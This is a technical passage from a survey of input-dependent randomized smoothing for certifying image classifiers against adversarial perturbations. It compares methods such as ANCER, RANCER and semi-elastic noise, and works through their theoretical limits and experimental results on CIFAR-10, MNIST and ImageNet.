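Eiras and colleagues compared fixed noise, the isotropic per-image search and ANCER on the same networks. Some networks were trained on noisy images, others with SmoothAdv or MACER. The ℓ1 tests used uniform noise and networks trained to give stable outputs under it. The table shows average certified radii, where a wrong answer counts as zero.

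| Dataset, norm and training | Fixed noise | Per-image σ | ANCER, enclosed ball | ANCER, proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, noisy images | 0.722 | 1.117 | 1.449 | 1.772 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, SmoothAdv | 0.834 | 1.011 | 1.224 | 1.573 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, MACER | 0.970 | 1.007 | 1.136 | 1.481 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, noisy images | 1.098 | 1.234 | 1.810 | 1.981 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, SmoothAdv | 1.287 | 1.428 | 1.807 | 1.965 |
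| CIFAR-10, ℓ1, uniform noise | 0.775 | 0.946 | 0.980 | 1.104 |
| ImageNet, ℓ1, uniform noise | 0.683 | 0.729 | 0.730 | 1.513 |

Choosing σ separately for each image, rather than using fixed noise, raises the average ℓ2 radius by 4 to 55 percent. Allowing the noise level to vary within an image enlarges the ℓ2 ball by another 13 to 47 percent. On ImageNet, most of the gain in the ball comes from this anisotropy. In the ℓ1 norm, anisotropy adds under 4 percent to the ball on CIFAR-10 and almost nothing on ImageNet, although it doubles the proxy radius there.

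Certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.5 shows a similar pattern for the networks trained on noisy images. On CIFAR-10 it rises from 51 percent with fixed noise to 62 percent with a per-image σ and 77 percent with ANCER. On ImageNet the figures are 56, 59 and 70 percent. But with MACER on CIFAR-10, fixed noise certifies the most images at radius 1.5, at 24 percent, compared with 17 percent for a per-image σ and 15 percent for ANCER.

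The ℓ2 ellipsoids are less elongated than one might expect. On ImageNet, their average proxy radius is only 9 percent larger than that of the enclosed ball, although in 150,528 dimensions this makes the volume about 10⁵⁶⁰⁰ times as large. For some CIFAR-10 images, the largest noise level is five times the smallest, but a few pixels can produce such a ratio.

Eiras and colleagues also counted how often ANCER did at least as well as both other methods on the same image. They report that its certificate is superior for at least 90 percent of images on every ℓ2 network except the one trained with MACER. They based this count on proxy radii, although they define one certificate as superior to another only if its region contains the other's. When the enclosed balls are compared instead, ANCER does at least as well on 83 percent of images for the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network, 73 percent for SmoothAdv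 and 50 percent for MACER. On ImageNet, the share is at least 90 percent.

A further test used the average of ANCER's patterns over all images as a fixed anisotropic pattern. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with SmoothAdv at σ = 1, the average ball radius was 0.565 with isotropic noise, 0.871 with ANCER, and 0.329 with the averaged pattern. Accuracy fell from 45 to 29 percent. The patterns do not transfer between images. But ANCER only raises noise levels above the isotropic solution, so the averaged pattern may also be too strong overall, and the test does not rule out a better fixed pattern.

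### Why the enclosed ball grows

The larger ball is surprising because ANCER never lowers a noise level below σ_iso, and extra noise enlarges the ball only if it makes the leading class more likely. To check whether the isotropic search had stopped too early, Eiras and colleagues gave it another 100 steps. Its noise levels were then similar to the smallest levels in ANCER's patterns, but ANCER's r was still much larger, so most of the gain comes from higher confidence.

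They conclude that ANCER's noise is better aligned with the decision boundaries. In their example images, the strongest noise mostly falls on the background, where it could hide misleading detail.

A less favourable explanation is that the noise pattern itself pushes the network towards a class. The search adjusts thousands of numbers to make the network more confident in whichever class leads, much as UCAN's generator can use the noise mean to convey a class. The ImageNet results for the network trained on noisy images are consistent with this. ANCER classifies 70 percent of images correctly and certifies 70 percent at radius 0.5, so nearly every correctly classified image has a certified ball of at least that radius. With fixed noise, 70 percent are classified correctly but only 56 percent are certified at radius 0.5.

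An attacker who perturbs the image also changes the pattern, and memory does not prevent this if the clean image was not processed first. Perturbing images within their certified balls and repeating the search would show how much of the added confidence remains.

### Ellipsoids that tilt

ANCER's ellipsoids can stretch only along the pixel axes. Suppose the prediction is constant in a strip between two parallel lines, each at distance 1 from x. If the strip runs along an axis, an ellipse centered at x can be arbitrarily long and still fit inside it. If the same strip is rotated by 45 degrees, an ellipse with half-axes a and b along the coordinate axes extends √((a² + b²)/2) from x toward each line, so a² + b² can be at most 2. The ellipse with the largest area is then a circle of radius 1, so anisotropy no longer increases the area.

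A tilted ellipsoid avoids this, and the certificate for a full covariance matrix applies to it, but the directions of its axes are hard to find. Hong and colleagues suggest restricting the matrix to a low-rank, block-diagonal or sparse form to save memory and computation, but they test only noise that is independent between pixels.

### RANCER: directions from the loss

Rumezhak's method, RANCER, uses the eigenvectors of the loss's Hessian as the ellipsoid's axes. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the input. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular, and its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves along them. RANCER then searches for the noise level along each axis, as ANCER does. It keeps every noise level within a chosen range around σ_iso, which replaces ANCER's floor at σ_iso and its reward for a large enclosed ball.

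The paper is inconsistent about which directions should get the most noise. Its theory section proposes more noise where the curvature is high and the classifier is fragile, but its two-dimensional example lengthens the ellipse along what it calls a safe direction. The certificate does not depend on which is right, because the search sets the lengths.

The Hessian also determines only a few of the ellipsoid's axes. The CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18, is piecewise linear in its input and has ten outputs, so the Hessian of its loss has at most ten non-zero eigenvalues almost everywhere. The other eigenvectors, at least 3,062 of them, share the eigenvalue zero, and any set of perpendicular directions in their subspace would do equally well. Most of the ellipsoid's axes therefore depend on the numerical routine and carry no information about the decision boundary.

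To keep its certificates sound, RANCER uses ANCER's memory with an overlap test adapted to tilted ellipsoids. The test uses full-matrix operations instead of a sum over pixels. Each stored direction matrix has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or about 38 megabytes at four bytes each, so 10,000 CIFAR-10 images need nearly 380 gigabytes. Certification took 19.1 seconds per image, compared with 7.65 for ANCER on the same hardware. Rumezhak lists the Hessian, the overlap test and the storage as the main sources of overhead, and recommends the method where robustness matters more than speed.

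| CIFAR-10 method | Ball, r = 0.25 | Ball, r = 0.5 | Ball, r = 1.0 | Average ball radius | Average proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise | 56% | 1% | 0% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Per-image σ | 38% | 15% | 1% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ANCER | 75% | 43% | 7% | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| RANCER | 81% | 48% | 11% | 0.53 | 0.80 |

RANCER improves on ANCER by 4 to 6 points at these radii, but the fixed-noise results show that the network was trained with very little noise. ANCER certified 77 percent of images at radius 0.5 in its own evaluation, which took the best of several networks, compared with RANCER's 48 percent. The isotropic search also did worse than fixed noise at radius 0.25, so it was probably badly tuned. Because RANCER changes both the axes and the limits on the noise levels, the comparison does not isolate the benefit of tilting.

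### Searching over all covariance matrices

Labarbarie, Hajri and Arnaudon (2022), in *Riemannian data-dependent randomized smoothing for neural networks certification*, optimize the directions and the noise levels together. Their noise is CZ, where Z is standard Gaussian and C is a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are the noise levels along its eigenvectors. They maximize the proxy radius plus a small reward for the enclosed ball, as ANCER does, and keep every eigenvalue at or above σ_iso.

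An ordinary gradient step could give C a negative eigenvalue. They therefore treat the valid matrices as a curved space and move along its shortest paths. If G is the gradient in this space and γ the step size, the update is

C_new = C^½ exp(γC^(−½)GC^(−½))C^½.

The matrix exponential always has positive eigenvalues, so C_new is valid too. Rotating the coordinates does not change distances in this space, so rotating the data only rotates the ellipsoid.

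Letting the ellipsoid tilt requires a lot of computation. For an MNIST image, ANCER chooses 784 noise levels, while C has 307,720 independent entries. Labarbarie and colleagues use 20,000 noisy copies in each of 100 steps, or two million per image, because smaller samples give less stable results. They tested only MNIST. They consider CIFAR-10 feasible but ImageNet very challenging, because the matrix exponential becomes computationally demanding in high dimensions.

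On MNIST, their method certified more images than ANCER at almost every proxy radius for all three training noise levels, with the largest advantage at proxy radii above 3. ANCER was slightly better only at small radii for the network trained at σ = 0.12. These results measure volume, so they don't show whether tilting enlarges the enclosed ball. The printed formula for r also lacks the factor of one half. If the experiments used the formula as printed, every axis of the ellipsoid would be doubled.

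The method has no memory or other mechanism to make certificates consistent. Labarbarie and colleagues call per-input smoothing a "little bit ambiguous" because it defines a separate network for each input. In their view, an attacker has to attack the network defined by the noise chosen for the clean input. The certificate holds under that assumption, but a deployed classifier that receives x + δ searches for a new C. Their results therefore apply to a classifier with C frozen at its value for x, and RANCER's memory would be one way to extend the guarantee to the deployed classifier.

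### Directions from the data

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (November 2026), a successor, avoids the search by estimating the covariance from the local geometry of the data around x. The method rescales the space so that the estimated covariance becomes isotropic, certifies an ordinary ball there, and maps the ball back to an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's long axes follow the directions in which similar data vary. The paper proves that the estimate converges to the true covariance of the data in these directions.

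Pfrommer and colleagues also take their directions from the data, but they use the same subspace for every input, so their certificate is valid without modification. A locally estimated covariance can differ between x and x + δ. The 2026 method fixes the covariance at its value for x during certification, which again gives a guarantee for frozen noise. But it does not tune the covariance to the network's confidence, which removes one way the noise could influence the prediction. A guarantee for the deployed classifier would still require a bound on how much the estimated covariance can change between x and x + δ.

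## Letting the noise level change slowly between inputs

The deployed classifier can have a valid certificate without a memory if σ(x) is a fixed function that changes slowly enough. The noise level at x + δ is then close to the level at x, so a proof can account for every value it might take. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how slowly σ must change. For images, it may change by only a few percent across a certified region, which leaves little room to improve on constant noise.

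### The worst-case ball

Suppose the noise level is σ₀ at x and σ₁ at x + δ, and the base classifier f returns class A with probability p_A under the noise at x. As in the constant-noise proof, the certificate covers x + δ only if the probability of the competing class B stays below one half there for every base classifier with this p_A.

When σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, the worst classifier returns B inside a ball centred at

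x + δσ₀²/(σ₀² − σ₁²)

and A everywhere else. The centre lies on the line from x through x + δ, beyond x + δ. With σ₀ = 0.5 and σ₁ = 0.49, it is about 25 times as far from x as x + δ is. As σ₁ approaches σ₀, the centre moves off to infinity and the ball grows, until the part of its surface near x is the flat boundary of the constant-noise proof. When σ₁ is larger than σ₀, class B gets everything outside a ball centred on the other side of x, at x − δσ₀²/(σ₁² − σ₀²).

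A Gaussian's probability inside a ball has no simple formula, but statisticians have a name for it. Take a Gaussian sample, measure its distance from a fixed point in units of the noise level, and square the result. This number follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which depends on the dimension d and on λ, the squared distance from the centre of the noise to the fixed point in the same units. Let F(λ, t) be the probability that the number is at most t. For the centre of the ball, the values of λ at x and x + δ are

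λ₀ = σ₀²‖δ‖²/(σ₀² − σ₁²)² and λ₁ = σ₁²‖δ‖²/(σ₀² − σ₁²)².

For σ₁ < σ₀, Súkeník and colleagues test a point x + δ in two steps:

1. Find the t for which F(λ₀, t) = 1 − p_A. This fixes the size of the ball.
2. Compute ξ = F(λ₁, tσ₀²/σ₁²), the probability of B at x + δ. The point passes if ξ is below one half.

For σ₁ > σ₀, the first step uses p_A instead of 1 − p_A, and the second step subtracts the result from 1. The paper's explicit formula for the ball's radius has a sign error in this case, but the test never uses that formula.

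### A limit of a few percent

The probability ξ grows with the length of δ, so it is smallest when δ = 0. If two noise levels fail the test even there, the proof cannot certify any pair of points that use them, however close together the points are. Súkeník and colleagues turn this into a simple condition. If σ₁ < σ₀ and

log(σ₁²/σ₀²) + 1 − σ₁²/σ₀² < 2 log(1 − p_A)/d,

then no certificate at x can cover x + δ.

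For a CIFAR-10 image with d = 3,072 and p_A = 0.999, the right-hand side is 2 × (−6.91)/3,072 ≈ −0.0045. The left-hand side is zero when the two levels are equal and falls as they move apart. It reaches −0.0045 at σ₁²/σ₀² ≈ 0.908, so the smallest allowed ratio σ₁/σ₀ is about 0.953. The table gives this ratio for other cases. The last column is the highest p_A one can establish with 100,000 samples.

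| Dataset | Dimensions | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 | p_A = 0.99993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| ImageNet | 196,608 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.993 |

The ImageNet row assumes 256 by 256 pixel images. With the usual 224 by 224 crop, which has 150,528 values, the limit at p_A = 0.999 is 0.993 instead of 0.994. A second inequality limits increases in the noise, and for the CIFAR-10 example it rules out ratios above about 1.048.

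These ratios are necessary but not sufficient, because the test becomes harder to pass as δ grows. With constant noise at σ = 0.5, the CIFAR-10 image in the example has a certified radius of 1.55. To certify a radius of just 1 with varying noise, σ₁ must stay above 0.953σ₀ everywhere within that radius, and the chi-squared test requires about 0.970σ₀ at the edge. The disc counterexample used far larger differences, but in 3,072 dimensions a 5 percent difference is enough to prevent a proof.

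Estimating the runner-up's probability separately does not remove the limit, because this replaces 1 − p_A in the inequality with p_B, and there is no reason to expect p_B to shrink as the dimension grows. Súkeník and colleagues also extended the older proof based on Rényi divergence to varying noise and found the same problem, because the divergence between two Gaussians with different noise levels grows with the dimension even if they have the same centre.

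### Why the dimension matters

In high dimensions, noise vectors drawn at the same level σ have nearly the same length, about σ√d. The standard deviation of the length is only about σ/√2, whatever the dimension d. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5, the typical length is 27.7 and the standard deviation is 0.35. The noise level can therefore be estimated quite precisely from the length of a single noise vector.

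The worst-case classifier exploits this. Suppose it returns B for every point within 26.6 of x and A for all others. At σ = 0.5, only one noisy copy in a thousand falls that close to x, so p_A = 0.999. At σ = 0.48, the typical length of the noise is 26.6, so half the copies fall inside the ball. A 4 percent drop in σ therefore makes B as likely as A, even though the image is unchanged. The exact limit on the ratio is 0.961, slightly stricter than the 0.953 from the inequality, which relies on an approximate bound for the chi-squared distribution.

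The typical lengths of the noise vectors at two noise levels differ by (σ₀ − σ₁)√d. This gap grows with the dimension d while the spread of the lengths stays the same, so smaller differences in σ become detectable. As a rule of thumb, the largest permissible relative drop in σ is Φ⁻¹(p_A)/√(2d).

A real network is unlikely to change its answer because the noise is 4 percent weaker. The limit comes from using only p_A in the proof, and a proof that used more information about f might allow larger changes in the noise level. Sun and colleagues avoid the limit by keeping the noise constant within each certified region.

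Higher resolution makes the problem worse. The distances between images and the useful certified radii grow in proportion, so the number of radii between two images stays the same, but σ can change less within each radius. Súkeník and colleagues conclude that the relative difference in σ between two typical images must shrink in proportion to 1/√d.

### No larger radius at the same noise level

Varying the noise also cannot enlarge a certificate directly. Súkeník and colleagues proved that for a given σ₀ and p_A, their radius never exceeds the constant-noise radius, whatever the function σ(x), because the flat-boundary classifier from the constant-noise proof is still one of the candidates. Beyond the constant-noise radius, x + δ lies on B's side of that boundary. Gaussian samples centered at x + δ then fall on B's side more than half the time at any noise level, so the certificate fails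 for every σ₁.

Any gain must therefore come from σ(x) assigning a better noise level σ₀ to the input in question. The constant-noise radius at σ₀ must exceed the radius at a single level used for all inputs by more than the certified radius shrinks because σ(x) varies.

A normal approximation shows how large this loss is. Súkeník and colleagues do not use it, but at the size of CIFAR-10 it agrees closely with their exact formulas. If the noise level at x + δ differs from σ₀ by a small fraction ρ, the test is approximately

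‖δ‖²/σ₀² + 2dρ² < (Φ⁻¹(p_A))².

The worst-case classifier can distinguish the noisy copies of x + δ from those of x by how far the noise has moved, which the first term measures, and by how much its length has changed, which the second term measures. The condition reduces to the constant-noise formula when ρ = 0 and to the rule of thumb above when δ = 0.

### Noise that changes in only a few dimensions

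The theorem assumes isotropic noise, whose level changes in all d dimensions at once. Súkeník and colleagues do not discuss noise whose level changes in only k dimensions, but one can deduce what happens. If the two distributions have the same centre, the density in each unchanged dimension is the same under both and cancels from the likelihood ratio. The worst-case classifier then uses only the k changed dimensions, so the limit depends on k rather than d.

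For example, if the noise level changes in only 100 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, the smallest permissible ratio at p_A = 0.999 falls from 0.953 to about 0.75. This deduction covers only the limit at δ = 0. A full certificate would also have to account for the perturbation, and for the fact that different perturbations may change the noise in different dimensions. The smallest permissible ratio does not fall for methods such as ANCER, which can change the noise level of every pixel.

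### A certificate for semi-elastic noise

To certify a whole ball around x, one would have to know σ at every point in it. Súkeník and colleagues avoid this by requiring a bound on how fast σ changes. A function σ(x) has semi-elasticity r if

|log σ(x) − log σ(x + δ)| ≤ r‖δ‖

for all x and δ. With r = 0.01, for example, moving the input by a distance of 1 changes the noise level by at most about 1 percent.

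At distance R from x, the noise level then lies between σ₀exp(−rR) and σ₀exp(rR). Only these two extremes need testing, because Súkeník and colleagues proved that if some level between σ₀ and an extreme fails the test, the extreme fails too. The certified radius is the largest R at which both extremes have ξ below one half. The guarantee covers the deployed classifier because it allows for any level that the classifier could compute at x + δ. It needs no record of earlier queries and does not depend on the order in which inputs arrive.

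Setting ρ = rR in the approximation gives

R ≈ σ₀Φ⁻¹(p_A)/√(1 + 2dr²σ₀²).

The numerator is the constant-noise radius, and the denominator accounts for the loss from letting σ vary. The table shows how much of the constant-noise radius remains under this approximation.

| Dataset | r | σ₀ = 0.12 | σ₀ = 0.25 | σ₀ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | over 99% | over 99% | 98% |
| MNIST | 0.02 | over 99% | 98% | 93% |
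| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | over 99% | 98% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 98% | 93% | 79% |
| ImageNet | 0.01 | 80% | 54% | 30% |

The loss grows with σ₀ because larger noise gives larger certified balls, and σ can change more across a larger ball. The formula also limits the certified radius, however large σ₀ is. On CIFAR-10 with 100,000 samples, the radius stays below about 4.9 for r = 0.01 and about 2.4 for r = 0.02.

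### Noise levels from the nearest training images

The certificate works for any semi-elastic function, but the function also has to be useful. Súkeník and colleagues wanted more noise far from the decision boundary and less noise close to it. They chose

σ(x) = σ_b exp(r(D(x) − m)),

where σ_b is a base level, D(x) is the average distance from x to its 20 nearest training images, and m is a constant. An image far from all the training images gets more noise, on the theory that it is probably far from the boundary too. In dense clusters, they expect the boundary to follow the data more closely, so images there get less noise.

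The function has semi-elasticity r by the triangle inequality. Moving x changes its distance to any fixed image by at most the distance moved, so the average D(x) also changes by at most that much. This holds even where one training image replaces another among the nearest 20, because D(x) does not jump there. The function uses no random search, so the same image always gets the same noise level.

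With r this small, the noise is close to constant. To double σ at r = 0.01, D(x) would have to increase by 69. An all-black CIFAR-10 image and an all-white one are only 55 apart, so their noise levels could differ by at most a factor of 1.74. The range is much narrower for ordinary photographs. An image with D(x) = 10 gets 5 percent more noise than one with D(x) = 5.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

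Súkeník and colleagues compared this function with constant noise at σ = 0.12, 0.25 and 0.50, using the constant level as σ_b and setting r to 0.01 or 0.02. They chose m so that the smallest noise levels were roughly equal to σ_b, which made the average level slightly higher than σ_b. On CIFAR-10 with r = 0.01, the averages were about 0.126, 0.263 and 0.53. They trained the networks with constant noise at about these average levels.

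The varying noise certified more images than constant noise at σ_b = 0.12 and 0.25, but generally fewer at 0.50. The clearest improvement was near the sampling limit on the radius, where certified accuracy dropped less abruptly because the limit was higher for some images than for others.

The approximate formula predicts this pattern. It assumes here that p_A is the same as with constant noise at σ_b. For a CIFAR-10 image with the average noise level and r = 0.01, the radius is then about 5 percent larger than with constant noise when σ_b = 0.12 and 3 percent larger when σ_b = 0.25, but 3 percent smaller when σ_b = 0.50. The extra noise increases the radius by more than the loss in the proof reduces it at the two lower levels, but not at the highest.

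The gain may come only from the higher average noise level, not from the variation. To test this, Súkeník and colleagues ran constant noise at the same average level. Compared with this baseline, varying noise had no advantage in certified accuracy on either dataset, even at σ_b = 0.12. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for accuracy and for the standard deviation of the per-class accuracies, both averaged over eight runs.

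| σ_b | Accuracy, constant σ_b | Accuracy, varying σ(x) | Accuracy, constant at the average | Class spread, constant σ_b | Class spread, varying σ(x) | Class spread, constant at the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 85.1% | 85.2% | 85.3% | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 0.25 | 79.2% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10.1 |
| 0.50 | 67.4% | 67.3% | 67.3% | 12.2 | 12.0 | 12.3 |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. The largest is 1.2 points at σ_b = 0.25, where accuracy with varying noise had a standard deviation of 1.3 points between runs. The class spread hardly changed either. On MNIST, accuracy was about 99 percent in every case, and the class spread stayed below one point. Varying the noise at this rate therefore reduces the ceiling problem, as a slightly higher constant noise level also does, but leaves the trade-off with accuracy and the imbalance between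 classes unchanged.

Training with varying noise had a larger effect, since the proof does not limit how fast σ can change during training. With a training rate of 0.04 and a certification rate of 0.01, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose at large radii, and the class spread at σ_b = 0.25 fell from 10.7 to 8.1 points. However, accuracy on clean images fell, especially at high noise levels. A training rate of 0.1 reduced accuracy further with almost no added robustness, and at σ_b = 0.50 it widened the class spread from 15.3 to 23.0 points. When Súkeník and colleagues compared a training rate of 0.01 with constant training noise of the same average level, constant noise was usually as good or better on CIFAR-10. They suggest combining varying noise at test time with slightly higher constant noise in training.

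Varying the noise worked better on artificial data than on photographs. Súkeník and colleagues built a dataset in which one class fills a narrow cone and the points are densest near its tip, so that distance to the training data is a good guide to distance from the boundary. In 18 dimensions, constant noise at σ = 1 gave an accuracy of 86.0 percent, while varying noise with σ_b = 0.8 and r = 0.05 gave 88.6 percent and larger certified radii. In 400 dimensions, r had to be as low as 0.005, and accuracy was 62.3 percent with either kind of noise. Súkeník and colleagues attribute the weaker results on photographs partly to the distance measure, because two images can show similar things but have very different pixel values. A σ(x) based on a better measure might help, but the same limit on its rate of change would apply.

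### Computation and numerical trouble

The extra computation is moderate. On CIFAR-10, certification took 15 to 20 seconds per image instead of about 15, and calculating σ(x) for the test images took about a minute in total. The deployed classifier also has to store the training images to compute distances to them.

Evaluating the chi-squared probabilities is harder. When σ₁ is very close to σ₀, the parameter λ becomes so large that standard software returns unreliable values. For semi-elastic noise, λ is roughly 1/(4r²σ₀²), or about 174,000 for σ₀ = 0.12 and r = 0.01. Súkeník and colleagues work around this by testing levels slightly further from σ₀ than the semi-elasticity allows. This is safe because a more extreme level is always harder to certify, but it can shrink the certified radius. It also requires thresholds tuned by hand for each dataset and each p_A.

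The method could not be made stable enough for ImageNet. Keeping 93 percent of the constant-noise radius there at σ₀ = 0.5 would require an r of about 0.00125, according to the approximate formula, and λ would then be about 640,000. Better numerical routines might fix the instability, but they would not relax the limit on σ(x).

### Moving the mean instead of the level

In *Certified Robustness via Locally Biased Randomized Smoothing*, Anderson and Sojoudi (2022) vary the mean of the noise instead of its level. They prove that zero-mean noise leaves a two-class linear classifier unchanged, even if the noise distribution depends on the input. No choice of σ(x) can therefore improve that classifier's decision boundary, but an input-dependent mean can.

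Suppose the base classifier computes a score s(x) and returns class +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. If the mean may have a length of at most α, the best choice points straight towards the true class. Since the true class is unknown at test time, Anderson and Sojoudi use the label y(x) of the nearest stored training point, either +1 or −1. The smoothed score is then

s(x) + αy(x)‖∇s(x)‖,

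where ∇s(x) is the gradient of the score. For a linear classifier, this equals the average score under the shifted noise. For other classifiers it is a linear approximation, which Anderson and Sojoudi adopt as the definition of their smoothed classifier. The formula contains no random sampling, and *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) points out that the method is "no longer randomized".

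The certificate must allow for a change in the mean at x + δ, just as Súkeník and colleagues allow for a change in σ. It does so by stopping before the nearest label can change. For a linear classifier and the ℓ2 norm, the radius is the smaller of two distances:

- the distance from x to the base classifier's boundary after shifting that boundary by α, and
- the distance from x to the nearest place where a stored point of the other class could become closer than the current nearest point.

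For example, suppose x lies 0.3 from the boundary of the base classifier, its nearest stored point has the same class, and α = 0.2. The first distance is 0.5. If the nearest-neighbour label stays the same within that distance, the certified radius rises from 0.3 to 0.5. But if that label could change at distance 0.3, the radius stays at 0.3. The method therefore helps only where the base classifier's boundary is closer to x than the nearest-neighbour boundary is. As α grows, the smoothed classifier turns into the nearest-neighbour classifier.

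For a nonlinear classifier, the gradient can also change between x and x + δ. If it changes by at most L per unit of distance, the first distance becomes the R that solves

LR² + (αL + ‖∇s(x)‖)R = |s̃(x)|,

where s̃(x) is the smoothed score. A larger α raises the right-hand side if the nearest neighbour agrees with the classifier, but the term αLR takes part of the gain back, because the size of the shift depends on a gradient that may itself change.

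This guarantee holds for the deployed classifier with certainty, but the assumption about L is demanding. A network with ReLU units, the most common kind, is piecewise linear, so its gradient jumps and in general no finite L exists. Anderson and Sojoudi use such a network in their MNIST experiment, which separates the digit 8 from all other digits using ten stored images, and they report only accuracy under attack. Their method resisted attacks better than Gaussian smoothing, but they note that the attacks targeted the base network and not the smoothed classifier, which may partly explain the result. They give certified radii only for a two-dimensional spiral dataset with a linear-type base classifier, where both the radii and the accuracy increased with α.

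The method also covers only two classes. According to *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023), this limits its practical use. Like the σ(x) of Súkeník and colleagues, it has to store training data.

### A learned noise level

Bergstrom and colleagues replace the stored training data with a small neural network that computes σ(x). They keep its output above a minimum σ_min and limit its Lipschitz constant Λ, so σ(x) differs between two inputs by at most Λ times the distance between them. Standard methods for scaling the network's weights can enforce this limit. The network can learn any pattern within the limit, and Bergstrom and colleagues train it to maximize the average certified radius.

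Their proof extends the Lipschitz argument for constant noise, in which Φ⁻¹(p) changes at a rate of at most 1/σ. With varying noise, a small step in x has two effects on a class probability p. It moves the centre of the noise, and it changes the noise level. The first effect is largest for a half-space and the second for a region outside a ball. Bergstrom and colleagues bound the two separately and add the bounds, which gives a rate of at most

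L = (1 + 2ΛK)/σ_min.

The certified radius is then (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))/(2L). If Λ = 0, this is the constant-noise formula with σ = σ_min.

The factor K equals q f(q)/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_min)), where f is the density of the ordinary chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom and q is the value that a variable with this distribution exceeds with probability p_min. The proof requires every class probability to stay between p_min and 1 − p_min, which the base classifier can ensure by mixing a tiny constant into its scores. The proof also requires K to be largest at p_min. Bergstrom and colleagues checked this by plotting the function for MNIST's 784 dimensions, but did not prove it in general.

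They also do not determine how K grows with the dimension. For large d and a fixed p_min, K approaches √(d/2), so 2K is about √(2d), the same factor that appears in the rule of thumb for isotropic noise. The learned network is therefore subject to the same limit. The bound is also looser than Súkeník and colleagues' bound, because no single base classifier can be the worst case for both effects at once. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ₀ = 0.5 and noise that changes by 1 percent per unit of distance, the semi-elastic certificate keeps about 93 percent of the constant-noise radius, while adding the two bounds keeps about 72 percent. Adding the bounds does give an explicit formula for the radius and requires no search over R.

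Bergstrom and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with σ_min = 0.65, Λ = 0.5 and p_min = 10⁻⁷. They report that it matched the accuracy of constant noise with σ = 0.25 and 0.5 at small radii, and the robustness of constant noise with σ = 1 at large radii. Certification took 9.29 milliseconds per image, compared with 9.23 to 9.27 for constant noise.

These results do not fit the stated settings. With those values, K is about 21.6 and L about 35. Since p_min keeps Φ⁻¹(p_A) below 5.2, no image could have a certified radius above roughly 0.15, yet the plotted comparison extends to radii of 3. Matching constant noise at σ = 0.5 for the same class probabilities would require Λ to be below about 0.007. That is a change of about 1 percent of σ_min per unit of distance, close to the rates that Súkeník and colleagues used.

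A possible explanation is that the training, which also penalizes large weights, pushed the network's actual Lipschitz constant far below 0.5, and that the certificates used this smaller value. The noise would then have been almost the same for every image, and the results would resemble those of constant noise at σ = 0.65. Bergstrom and colleagues compared their method only with constant noise at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so a run at 0.65 would help test this explanation.

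## Certifying the choice of noise level

If σ(x) varies gradually, it can change by only a few percent within a certified region. A function that jumps between a few values can vary far more, provided that each certificate stops before the nearest jump. Within that distance, the deployed classifier adds the same noise at x + δ as at x, so the constant-noise formula holds. The hard part is proving the distance to the nearest jump. One approach does this with a memory of stored regions. Two later methods need no memory because they certify the choice of noise level with the same kind of noisy vote that certifies a label.

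### A cascade of noise levels

Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, try several noise levels in a cascade, from highest to lowest. In their base classifier, a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise from images) cleans each noisy copy, and an ordinary classifier then labels the result. The same diffusion model works at every noise level, so the smoothed classifiers at different levels tend to agree. Networks trained separately for each level worked less well together. On CIFAR-10, a cascade of them labelled 71 percent of images correctly, compared with 81 percent for a cascade with a shared diffusion model.

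In the main experiments, the cascade uses the noise levels σ = 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25, starting at 1.0. If one class has a probability above a threshold p₀, normally one half, the cascade returns that class. Otherwise it tries the next lower level. If no level has a class above the threshold, it abstains. An image that tolerates strong noise can therefore have a large radius, while a more delicate image can still get a label at a lower level.

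### Why a rejection needs a certificate

Suppose that for a photograph of a cat at σ = 1.0, "dog" gets 48 percent of the votes and "cat" gets 30 percent. The cascade rejects this level and moves to σ = 0.5, where "cat" gets 95 percent. The constant-noise formula gives a radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.95) ≈ 0.82.

This radius is wrong for the whole cascade. At σ = 1.0, a perturbation slightly longer than 0.05 can raise "dog" above 50 percent, since Φ⁻¹(0.52) ≈ 0.05. The cascade would then stop at the first level and return "dog" without reaching the level with the certificate for "cat".

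The certificate must therefore also cover every level that the cascade rejected on the way. Suppose it stops at level σ_k with class A, which has probability p there. For each higher level σ_j and each other class y, let p_j,y be the probability of y at that level. For p₀ = ½, Jeong and Shin prove that the label cannot change within

R = min{σ_kΦ⁻¹(p), min over j and y of σ_jΦ⁻¹(1 − p_j,y)}.

The proof uses the fact that moving the input changes σΦ⁻¹ of any class probability by at most the distance moved. Within the first bound, A keeps its majority at level σ_k, and within the second, no other class can gain a majority at a higher level. Each higher level then either rejects the perturbed input or returns A, and the final label is A in either case.

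A narrow rejection can limit the certified radius as much as a narrow majority can. In the example, R is 0.05. If "dog" had only 20 percent of the votes at σ = 1.0, the second bound would be 0.84 and the full radius of 0.82 would be valid.

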